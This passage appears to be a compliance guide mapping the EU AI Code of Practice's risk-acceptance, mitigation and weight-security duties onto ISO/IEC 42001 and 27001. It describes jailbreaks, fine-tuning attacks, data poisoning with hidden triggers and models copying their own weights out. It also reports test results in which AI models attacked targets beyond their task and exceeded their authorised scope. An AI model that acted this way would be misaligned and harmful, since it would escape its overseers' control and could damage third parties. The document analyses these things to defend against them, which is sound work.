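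Suppose a company rates likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and treats any risk that scores above 12. It rates cyber misuse of its chatbot 3 for likelihood and 5 for consequences, which gives a score of 15. It then adds a filter and lowers the likelihood to 2, which reduces the score to 10. According to Cyberday, designated management must formally approve both the treatment plan and the remaining risk, so the company conforms once a director signs for both.

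Clause 6.1.3 does not forbid managers from accepting a risk that still exceeds the criteria after treatment. An auditor would expect to see a reason and a record, but the company could release the product.

### What Measure 4.1 requires of the criteria

For each systemic risk, a Signatory must normally define tiers by what a model can do. It may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities or the estimated risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the Signatory may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies for every model. For example, a Signatory could use other criteria for concentration of power, but not for cyber offence.

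The tiers must be measurable. "The model gives attackers meaningful uplift" does not qualify until the provider explains how it will test uplift, against what baseline, and how large an increase counts as meaningful. Vague thresholds like this one were common in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and eight got 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. OpenAI did better with a threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The criteria came largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. The scores also cover public documents, and the Frameworks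 that Signatories give the AI Office may be more precise.

At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, the provider would have no defined point at which further capability gains call for stronger safeguards. If a new model reaches the top tier, the provider must add another above it.

A Signatory must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The overall risk needs separate thought because risks can combine. A model might fall just short of the tiers that require stronger safeguards for cyber offence and for loss of control. An agent that sometimes ignores its instructions and can also break into networks could be more dangerous than either result suggests. Stelling and colleagues found no company that showed its thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance, so many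 providers will have to write this justification from scratch.

Finally, the provider applies its criteria with a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- the sources of risk may change, for instance if a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments proved inaccurate in the past;
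- the safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them or switches them off, or because the model itself undermines them.

The Code does not set the size of the margin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks already differ in how they define tiers and in how much margin they leave between test results and thresholds. The same level of risk may therefore be tier 3 at one company and tier 2 at another.

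Measure 4.1 is *partly covered*. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria and a comparison of risks against them, but not capability tiers, a justification to a regulator or a safety margin.

### A worked example with 3 completions in 10 attempts

In this invented example, a provider's Framework puts a model in tier 3 for cyber offence if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least half of its attempts. At tier 3, the provider has to filter cyber requests and restrict the model's strongest cyber abilities to vetted customers. A new model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The measured rate of 30% is below the 50% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 65%.

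The table compares four rules the provider might have adopted. The upper limits in the middle rows come from a method that puts the limit at or above the true success rate in at least 80% or 95% of repeated tests. The last column gives the chance that each rule would place a model below tier 3 when its true success rate is exactly 50%.

| What the provider compares with 50% | Value for this model | Decision | Chance of missing a model exactly at the tier |
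|---|---|---|---|
| The measured rate, with no margin | 30% | Below tier 3 | 38% |
| The upper limit at 80% confidence | 48% | Below tier 3 | 17% |
| The upper limit at 95% confidence | 61% | Treat as tier 3 | 1% |
| The top of the 95% interval | 65% | Treat as tier 3 | 1% |

The same ten attempts lead to opposite decisions depending on the rule. The rule without a margin would be hard to defend, since it would miss nearly two in five models that had just reached the tier. Stricter rules, however, impose tier 3 safeguards on some models that don't need them. The provider can avoid some of these unneeded safeguards by testing more. If the model completed 15 of 50 attempts, the top of the interval would fall to about 45%, and the model would be below tier 3 under all four rules.

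More attempts would not remove the other uncertainties. Suppose the provider allows 10 percentage points for attackers who get more out of the model than its testers did, and another 10 for improvements before the next full assessment. The model would then count as tier 3 even if thousands of attempts confirmed a true rate of 30%. The provider could justify a smaller allowance by showing how little its earlier models' scores rose after release. It could also argue that adding the allowances is too strict, because both worst cases are unlikely to occur together. The Code does not prescribe a method, but the provider has to explain its choice.

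If the provider treats the model as tier 3, it then has to assess how well its safeguards work. In the previous section's illustration, criminal groups carried out 1.2 successful attacks a year at a 30% success rate. A filter that stops nine in ten of these would reduce the figure to 0.12. If attackers share a trick that gets past the filter half the time, the figure is 0.6, five times as high. The provider needs evidence for whichever figure it uses, and it still has to argue that the result is acceptable, because the Code sets no limit on the number of attacks.

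The provider should have a fairly short record to show an ISO auditor. According to Elevate Consult, the record covers the treatment decision, the remaining risk, the owner of each control and the progress of the work. The Code requires more in almost every entry.

| Entry | Enough for an ISO auditor | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% completion, set before the test | Why 50%, and what attackers could do with such a model |
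| Result | 3 of 10, compared with the threshold | The margin for testing errors, later improvements and failing safeguards |
| Treatment | The chosen controls and who is responsible for them | Evidence that the controls withstand attempts to defeat them |
| Acceptance | A designated manager's approval | Why the cyber risk and the overall risk are acceptable |
| Next tier | Nothing | At least one tier that the model has not reached |

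An auditor could accept any of the four rules. But clause 6.1.2 requires repeated assessments to produce consistent, valid and comparable results, so the auditor would have grounds to object if the provider switched to a more lenient rule after seeing the score. To avoid that, the provider should write the rule, the number of attempts and the margin into the Framework before testing begins. Any later change will then appear in the changelog with a reason.

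### When a model fails the criteria

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to make them acceptable before it proceeds. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. The measures available to it include:

1. withholding the model, restricting its availability (for instance through licence terms), or withdrawing or recalling it, as necessary;
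2. adding safety or security mitigations;
3. identifying, analysing and judging the risks again.

A Signatory must always do the second and third. A provider that added a filter and then released the model without checking whether the filter had made the risk acceptable would therefore breach the Measure.

The rule also applies during training. If a model reaches tier 3 and the provider has no tier 3 safeguards, the provider has to stop training or put the safeguards in place before continuing. A provider can't recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters, so for an open model the decision has to hold for as long as copies exist. This is a strong reason for a wider margin.

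ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable rule. Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to carry out its treatment plan, check that it works and revise it if it doesn't, but the organisation can keep the product on the market in the meantime. Control A.6.2.5 comes closest, because it requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and ensure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment. A provider can include a positive decision under Measure 4.2 among those requirements, and add a similar check before each major stage of training and before staff begin using a model internally. Measure 4.2 is *partly covered*.

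Published policies were often weaker than this rule. Stelling and colleagues looked for clear commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. xAI's framework, for example, provided that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Because xAI has signed the Safety and Security Chapter, its Framework now needs a firm commitment.

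### Safety mitigations and risk treatment

Risk treatment under ISO/IEC 42001 and safety mitigation under Commitment 5 both reduce risk, but risk treatment is broader. ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, lists sharing a risk as a form of treatment, such as through contracts or insurance. A provider that insures itself against claims from cyberattack victims has treated a risk to its own finances. The insurance does nothing to prevent an attack on a hospital, so it can't serve as a safety mitigation under the Code.

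Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against attempts to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues give two examples: jailbreaking, in which users write prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove them. The provider also has to consider how it will release the model, because filters work while users can reach the model only through the provider's service, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

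The Code gives eight kinds of mitigation as examples, including tools that help other companies reduce the risk, ways to make groups of AI agents safer, and defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards. The table matches four of the more familiar kinds with Annex A.

| Safety mitigation | Closest Annex A control | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A.7.4 and A.7.6: data quality and preparation | Evidence that removing the data weakens the dangerous ability or tendency |
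| Filtering inputs and outputs | A.6.2.6: operation and monitoring | Tests by people trying to get past the filter |
| Training the model to refuse requests | A.6.2.2: requirements and specification | Tests with jailbreaks, and with fine-tuning where users could do it |
| Giving access in stages | A.6.2.5: deployment | Rules for vetting users and for deciding when to widen access |

A provider can list its jailbreak tests as its own controls in the Statement of Applicability. Clause 6.1.3, as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, requires an organisation to "determine all controls that are necessary" for the risk treatment it has chosen. But an organisation that judges such tests unnecessary can conform to the standard without them, so Measure 5.1 is *partly covered*.

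The provider should also set a target for each safeguard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% in a defined test. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies at 10% or lower for such numerical targets. Without a target, a provider that has tested a filter will struggle to show that the filter was good enough.

### Who judges the provider's own tiers

Providers write their own tiers and margins under the Code too. A company could set tier 3 so high that none of its models will reach it for years, or choose a margin so small that it never changes a decision. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria, and that choices such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety though companies don't have to disclose them as decisions.

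That overstates the problem for Signatories. They must justify their criteria in the Framework and detail their safety margins in the Model Report, and the AI Office receives both. The AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of the model and request corrective measures. In the example above, it could run the network attack 50 times to find out whether the model belongs in tier 3, which a certification auditor would not do.

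Martino Lena's objection is stronger where several choices are defensible. One provider might put tier 3 at a 30% success rate and another at 70%, both with competent reasons, and the Code gives the AI Office no number for choosing between them. The duty to justify tiers also matters only if the AI Office uses its powers on this subject. The technology commissioner did not mention tiers or margins when she described the safety questions the AI Office sent in August 2026.

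Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing how companies make them. That would help the AI Office compare providers. Until it exists, a provider can make its own choices visible by recording which thresholds it considered, which it rejected and why.

### Three decisions from 2026

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capabilities on 1 September 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It was the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

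In form, this fits Measure 4.2 well. A model that reaches a high tier can still be released if the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and the Code lists both refusals and staged access among its examples. OpenAI had also acted early, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to Reuters, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. These steps resemble the Code's duty to act when a risk may soon become unacceptable.

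It is harder to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous cyber activity, switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task through their software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test didn't cover the released product, but the results suggest that OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on the classifiers. OpenAI's safety margin would have to allow for people getting around the classifiers and for the model acting on its own in ways they miss.

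With Astra, OpenAI may also have no risk tier left that its models haven't reached. Critical was the highest cyber level in the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. If Critical matches the top tier in the Framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code, the company has to define a higher tier.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Mythos, which it restricted to vetted partners under Project Glasswing. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* correctly treats this as an example of the staged access that the Code suggests, but a provider still has to show that restricting access makes the risk acceptable.

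OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Measure 4.2 mentions not releasing a model as its first option, so on release this decision fits the Measure best of the three. But the Measure also covers development and use, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are exempt. If engineers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra as a coding agent, its tendency to exceed its authority would still matter. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had said, shortly before news of the shelving, that it would pause most training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. If that pause included GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI came close to meeting the rest of the Measure, at least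 while the pause lasted.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, fits the Code least well. It took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no exception for a provider's competitive position, so if Anthropic judged a model's risks unacceptable, it could not continue developing that model just because a rival was close behind.

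The new policy alone does not show that Anthropic has breached the Code. A company can keep a stricter Framework for the Code alongside a looser general policy, and no reported decision shows Anthropic proceeding with a risk it had judged unacceptable. But if the Framework it gives the AI Office contains the same exception, the exception conflicts with Measure 4.2. ISO/IEC 42001 would not prevent such a change. Clause 6.3 requires an organisation to plan changes to its AIMS, and a company could relax its criteria and keep its certificate if it planned and documented the change.

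### Marginal risk clauses

Anthropic's exception is a "marginal risk" clause, which lets a provider relax safeguards because rivals' models already carry the same risk. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in 2025. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed already stated that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

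The argument behind these clauses is reasonable. Withholding a new model may prevent very little harm if criminals can already get the same help cheaply and easily from another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and recommends comparing them with existing tools and proprietary models. It also notes that most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically, so a provider that relies on the argument may have little evidence for it.

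The argument fails when several companies use it. Suppose two companies each offer a model that helps with the same attack. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would change little, because attackers would switch to the other. If both rely on that claim, neither adds safeguards and the public bears the full risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

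The Code allows a provider to compare its model with a safe reference model, but the provider has to show that the reference model is safe. Under a marginal risk clause, the provider instead points to a rival's model because that model is dangerous.

The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's Signatories that the AI Office chairs to keep their application of the Code consistent. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told Signatories they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It describes them as clauses under which a provider advances its models' capabilities in response to competitors. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes them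 more broadly, as covering any change of safety approach.

The German trade publication Digital Magazin adds that the AI Office published its report on the meeting on 3 August and attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. It also says that a provider must document which rival model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, though this seems to be the magazine's own interpretation of the conditions. The magazine reports that the AI Office has not yet settled how to decide whether a rival's model is less safe. All three accounts are second-hand, so a Signatory should read the AI Office's report before relying on one of these clauses.

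The AI Office's position is more lenient than the text of Measure 4.2, which has no exceptions. The two are compatible if a clause only affects how a provider argues that a risk is acceptable, for instance by showing that its model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. A clause that lets a provider proceed despite a risk it has judged unacceptable would still conflict with the Measure. The exception Semafor described is hard to defend on this basis because it depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors rather than on how much risk its model adds.

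A provider that wants to keep a marginal risk clause in its Framework would be on firmer ground if the clause required it to:

- name the rival model and test it on the same tasks as its own;
- estimate the total risk to the public as well as the part its own model adds;
- keep every safeguard that still reduces the risk;
- get approval from the body that oversees systemic risk, not just from the executives who want to release the model;
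- inform the AI Office before using the clause, and restore the safeguards if the rival model becomes safer or leaves the market.

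## Protecting the model's weights

A model's weights, which the Code calls parameters, are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring.

Commitment 6 requires a Signatory to protect its models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. The duty begins during development and ends only when the Signatory publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. A Signatory that retires a model but keeps its parameters on a backup server must still protect them.

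RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. These figures are now old, but the gap between them explains why the weights are such an attractive target. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

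A competitor or a foreign state can also gain a lot by stealing training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods are harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal them. The Code's detailed security measures concentrate on weights, so a provider that follows them closely could still leak the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

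### The attackers in the Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, a Signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the Signatory expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

Samwald and colleagues define a non-state external threat as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation. A well-funded criminal group would fit this description.

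A provider's security goal should specify the attackers it covers, so "industry-leading security" would not be adequate. A provider could write that its security must withstand a ten-person criminal group working for six months, any employee or contractor with access to the weights, and its own AI agents. If a model would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, the provider should expect one to try to steal it and add state attackers to the goal.

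The definition is based on how many people and how much money the attackers have, but AISI's simulated network attacks showed that capable models can now do part of the attackers' work. Four people with good AI tools might therefore be comparable to ten professionals without them, so a provider would do better to describe what attackers can do than to rely on headcount.

The Code doesn't specify how reliably the security must work. If each group of this kind has a 5% chance of success and 20 groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A provider should therefore estimate both the number of attempts and the strength of each in its risk assessment.

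### Models weaker than one anyone can download

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly available for download. The reason is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

For this comparison, "model" means a single version. A provider might have a small general version that is weaker than a downloadable model, and a version fine-tuned for biology that is stronger than the downloadable model in that field. The Code does not say whether a model must be weaker in every respect to be exempt. But its recitals call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, so the provider should not treat the biology version as exempt.

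As open models improve, more models will qualify for the exemption. The blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are open-weight, so anyone can download them. A provider that relies on the exemption should record which open model it used for comparison, the test results and the date, and should repeat the comparison when it adds tools or trains the model further.

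Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent exemption from its duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity. A provider with an exempt model can argue that modest protection is adequate because a theft would add little risk, but leaving the model unprotected would be unwise.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 supply

None of the nine objectives in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is about security. The guidance in Annex B mentions model stealing as a threat to consider. An organisation can also treat theft of the weights as an AI risk under clause 6.1 and choose its own controls for it.

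The material a certified provider can reuse for Commitment 6 comes mostly from ISO/IEC 27001. The 2022 edition of that standard has 93 reference controls on subjects such as access, encryption, staff screening and incident response. A provider can use the same internal audits and management reviews for its AIMS and for an information security management system (ISMS) under ISO/IEC 27001.

The two standards don't explain exactly how the systems should fit together. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, recommends starting from the ISMS. An organisation first identifies which existing controls address AI security risks, then extends those that fall short and adds new ones for risks specific to AI. He tested how far Germany's national security framework, IT-Grundschutz, could describe common AI systems, and concluded that it needed four new modules, on AI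 governance, data, models and platforms.

Pötsch writes about high-risk AI systems under Article 15 of the Act, so his modules would not satisfy Commitment 6. His method still works well for that commitment. A provider can keep its patching process unchanged, extend its asset inventory to include every copy of the weights, and write a new control for models that might try to escape.

### The 25 objectives in Appendix 4

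Measure 6.2 requires a Signatory to meet its Security Goal with appropriate mitigations, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. The appendix contains 25 mitigation objectives in five groups and gives at least one method for each objective. Its second and third groups refer to "unreleased" parameters. On the natural reading, these include the parameters of a model that customers use through an online service, since the customers never receive the files.

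The last column of the table counts the objectives for which at least one of the two standards has a control or requirement on the same subject, even if the Code requires more. The counts depend on judgement, and another assessor might classify one or two objectives differently.

| Group | Mitigation objectives | ISO/IEC 42001 alone | Both standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security (4) | Prevent unauthorised network access; reduce social engineering; reduce malware and misuse of portable devices; reduce exploitation of software vulnerabilities | Not covered | Partly covered (4 of 4) |
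| Stored parameters (6) | Account for every copy; prevent copying to unmanaged devices; protect parameters in transport and at rest; in temporary storage; during use; and from physical access | Not covered | Partly covered (4 of 6) |
| Interfaces to parameters (4) | Prevent unnecessary access; find vulnerabilities and leaks in the software; reduce the risk of exfiltration; limit exposure to insiders and compromised accounts | Not covered | Partly covered (3 of 4) |
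| Insider threats (4) | Screen people who seek access; train staff to recognise threats; reduce the risk of a model copying itself out; prevent sabotage of training and use | Partly covered, for training data only | Partly covered (3 of 4) |
| Assurance (7) | Obtain outside reviews where internal expertise is inadequate; test access controls by simulated attack; test public-facing software; test insider safeguards; let third parties report problems; detect suspicious activity; respond to it | Partly covered, for third-party reports only | Partly covered (4 of 7) |

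The two standards together address 18 of the 25 objectives. The other seven concern parameters in temporary storage, parameters during use, limits on output, isolation of the model, red-teaming, bug bounties and tests of staff integrity.

General security comes closest to *covered*, but an organisation can exclude an ISO/IEC 27001 control if it gives reasons, and the Code is more specific. For example, Appendix 4 lists 802.1x authentication, which checks each device before it joins a network. It also requires a review at least every six months of who and what may access the parameters, while an ISO auditor could accept a yearly review.

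Measure 6.1 is *not covered* by ISO/IEC 42001 alone. It is *partly covered* by ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 together, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires a security risk assessment but does not require the organisation to name the attackers it must withstand. Measure 6.2 is *partly covered* in both cases, although ISO/IEC 42001 alone covers very little of it.

### Finding every copy of the weights

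ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on keeping an inventory of information and related assets. An organisation could satisfy it with a single entry listing "production model weights" and their owner, but Appendix 4 requires a secure registry of all devices and locations where parameters are stored.

A useful entry in that registry would include the model version, device, location, purpose, the person who approved the copy and the deletion date. The provider should also scan its storage regularly and compare the results with the registry. The scan should look for unusually large files and model file formats as well as exact duplicates, because fine-tuned or compressed copies contain different data from the original.

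RAND treats this as fairly basic work and includes monitoring copies at the second of its five security levels. It found that concentrating the weights on a few monitored systems makes many other protections possible. Limiting the copies researchers can make for convenience leaves the provider with fewer to guard.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the machine's operating system cannot read.

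The process works roughly as follows:

1. The provider stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. When a server starts, its hardware produces a signed statement of the software in the protected area. This is called attestation.
3. The key system compares the statement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key system releases the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights there.

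If a technician changed the software so that it copied the weights, the third step would fail. A flaw in approved software could still leak the weights, so the provider also has to review that software carefully.

The Code requires confidential computing "as appropriate", which allows for providers whose chips don't support it across a large cluster. ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on cryptography, but an organisation can conform by encrypting only stored data and network traffic.

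### Limiting how fast data can leave

Appendix 4 gives output rate limiting as one way to make exfiltration harder. Frontier models are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a provider's systems makes their weights take longer to steal.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If the provider limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying them takes about 18.5 days. A thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size still needs about 4.6 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

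If a popular service sends 10,000 users 100 tokens per second each, at about 4 bytes per token, it legitimately sends out 4 megabytes per second, or 2 terabytes in less than six days. A limit on total outgoing data that is high enough to serve every customer would not stop a thief who could hide stolen data in ordinary traffic. The provider also needs limits for each account and alerts for unusual destinations or patterns.

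An attacker who takes over a server may be able to switch off a limit in its software, but not one in separate hardware on the network. RAND recommends hardware limits only at its fourth level, so a provider that uses software limits should explain why they are strong enough against the attackers named in its Security Goal.

### When the model is the insider

The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as people. A model might copy its own weights to an outside server, or sabotage the training of another model. This concern is no longer purely theoretical. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their software carried out unplanned attacks on other companies during tests.

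The Code lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments such as virtual machines, as a safeguard against self-exfiltration. It also lists checks of the training data for signs of tampering, to guard against sabotage. Those checks would miss a weakness that an AI coding agent inserts into the software that guards the weights. A provider that uses AI coding agents should also have someone review security-related changes, and the reviewer should not be another copy of the same model.

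Company security procedures usually assume that insiders are people. A provider can adapt several of them:

- Give each agent its own account instead of letting it use an engineer's login, so that the logs show who did what.
- Do not let agents read the weight files or change their own permissions, sandbox or monitoring.
- Leave fake passwords where an agent could find them and raise an alert if it uses one.
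- Treat a new model version as a new insider, and repeat the tests before giving it the old version's access.

The closest equivalent to a background check for a model is an evaluation of its propensities under Commitment 3, such as whether it exceeds its instructions when a task becomes difficult. Background checks still apply to people, including contractors who might gain access to the parameters, and the Code keeps them in place when it gives independent evaluators access to a model.

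Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two more ways AI can weaken security from inside. A coding assistant with broad access might show confidential material to staff who aren't allowed to see it. An adversary might also poison training data so that a model leaks secrets when it receives a particular trigger. Their work concerns training methods, but the same problems could affect a provider's passwords and encryption keys that protect the weights.

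According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office's August 2026 requests covered physical, human and AI-related risks to models. A provider that could describe only its defences against human attackers would therefore have an incomplete answer.

### When a provider can use a different safeguard

Appendix 4 sets fixed objectives, but a Signatory may replace most of the listed methods, for example to suit its organisation or digital infrastructure. The replacement must achieve the same objective, and cost alone does not justify a weaker result.

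For example, instead of storing encryption keys on the required Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in a computer, a provider might use a central hardware security module, a dedicated device that stores keys for many servers. The provider would need to show that an attacker who takes over one server could not extract the keys, and explain what would happen if someone compromised the central device.

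In the Model Report, the provider has to justify how each alternative achieves its objective. It also describes its Security Goal, its security mitigations and how they meet that goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. Alignment with ISO/IEC 27001 is relevant, but the provider still has to connect its controls to the attackers it named.

A provider can also introduce mitigations in stages as a model becomes more capable. An early checkpoint may need less protection than the finished model. The provider can use the capability forecasts in its Framework to decide when each stage begins.

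### Comparing the goal with RAND's security levels

The Code names RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of relevant guidance. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's definitions of those classes.

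| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks and up to $10,000 | Monitoring of weight copies, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million; also insiders | Restricted interfaces, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
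| SL4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million and state resources | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion and state resources | All earlier measures, plus further ones |

The Code's definition of a non-state external threat matches that of the SL3 attacker almost word for word, apart from the currency. SL3 is therefore a sensible minimum for a provider covered by Commitment 6, though neither document states this. If state attackers belong in the Security Goal, the provider should aim for SL4 or higher. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

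But the measures in SL3 and Appendix 4 differ. Appendix 4 includes confidential computing, which RAND lists only at SL4. SL3 includes decoys for attackers and monitoring of the whole supply chain, which Appendix 4 does not list. RAND's levels also focus on theft by people, so reaching SL3 doesn't prove that a provider can contain its own model. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A provider can use them to check whether its plans are ambitious enough, but it still has to go through Appendix 4 item by item.

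### What developers claim about their security

Developers publish little that would let an outsider assign them a RAND level. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but acknowledged that this was not public information. If the estimate was right, most laboratories had not reached the level that matches the Code's external attacker.

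When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that the security measures were mainly designed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers and included early limits on outgoing bandwidth. However, the policy then in force excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. A Security Goal with that exclusion would be hard to reconcile with Measure 6.1, which requires protection against insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the goal it gives the AI Office may be broader.

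Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended protection broadly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do, but this does not show that Google had reached those levels. OpenAI's public summary of its Framework contains even less that an outsider can check.

Commercial pressure may explain part of the delay. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI laboratories want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. The SL5 Task Force is developing prototypes for the highest security level, SL5, but still has to turn it into a standard that companies can adopt.

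Providers writing their own goals can consult the security mitigations section of METR's example Framework, though METR cautions that the example may not fully adhere to the Code.

### Two certificates and an exposed research cluster

Suppose a company holds certificates for both ISO standards. Its AIMS covers the products it sells, and its ISMS covers corporate IT and the servers that run the public service. Neither scope includes the clusters where researchers train and modify models.

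The company then compiles its registry and finds 23 copies of its best model's weights, any one of which would be enough for an attacker. Fourteen are on production servers within the certified scope of the ISMS. Three are on the training cluster, five on the research cluster and one on hardware at a customer's site.

A criminal group tricks a researcher into revealing a password. The research cluster doesn't require a second form of authentication, so the group logs in and copies the weights over a fast connection in under half an hour. Both certificates could remain valid, because the auditors never had to examine the cluster. To prevent this, the company should extend the ISMS to every location in the registry, or move the weights to locations the ISMS already covers.

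Even with the right scope, the company might never have tested its controls against the attackers in its Security Goal. Many penetration tests are short. Two testers working for two weeks put in 20 person-days, while ten attackers working for four months put in about 850, more than 40 times as much. The shorter test is therefore weak evidence of what the larger group could do.

The company can save testers months of preparation by giving them design documents, source code and an ordinary researcher's account, so it doesn't need to pay them for 850 days. RAND recommends similar access at SL3, along with an elite external team, substantial funding and tests of insider threats.

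The testers should try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the real weights. The security team should not know when the test will happen. The company should record which alerts went off, how long staff took to respond and how much data left the network. The company can also run a separate test in which an AI agent is given a task and an apparent way out of its sandbox. If data gets out in either test, the company has to fix the weakness and reconsider whether the risk from theft is acceptable under Commitment 4.

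## Reporting the model to the AI Office

Once a provider has decided that a model's risks are acceptable, Commitment 7 of the Code requires it to explain that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Most of the facts in the report come from work under the earlier commitments, and a certified provider will have some of them on file in its AIMS. It won't have the argument that connects them, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an organisation to explain to a regulator why its risks are acceptable.

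### Describing the model and how it should behave

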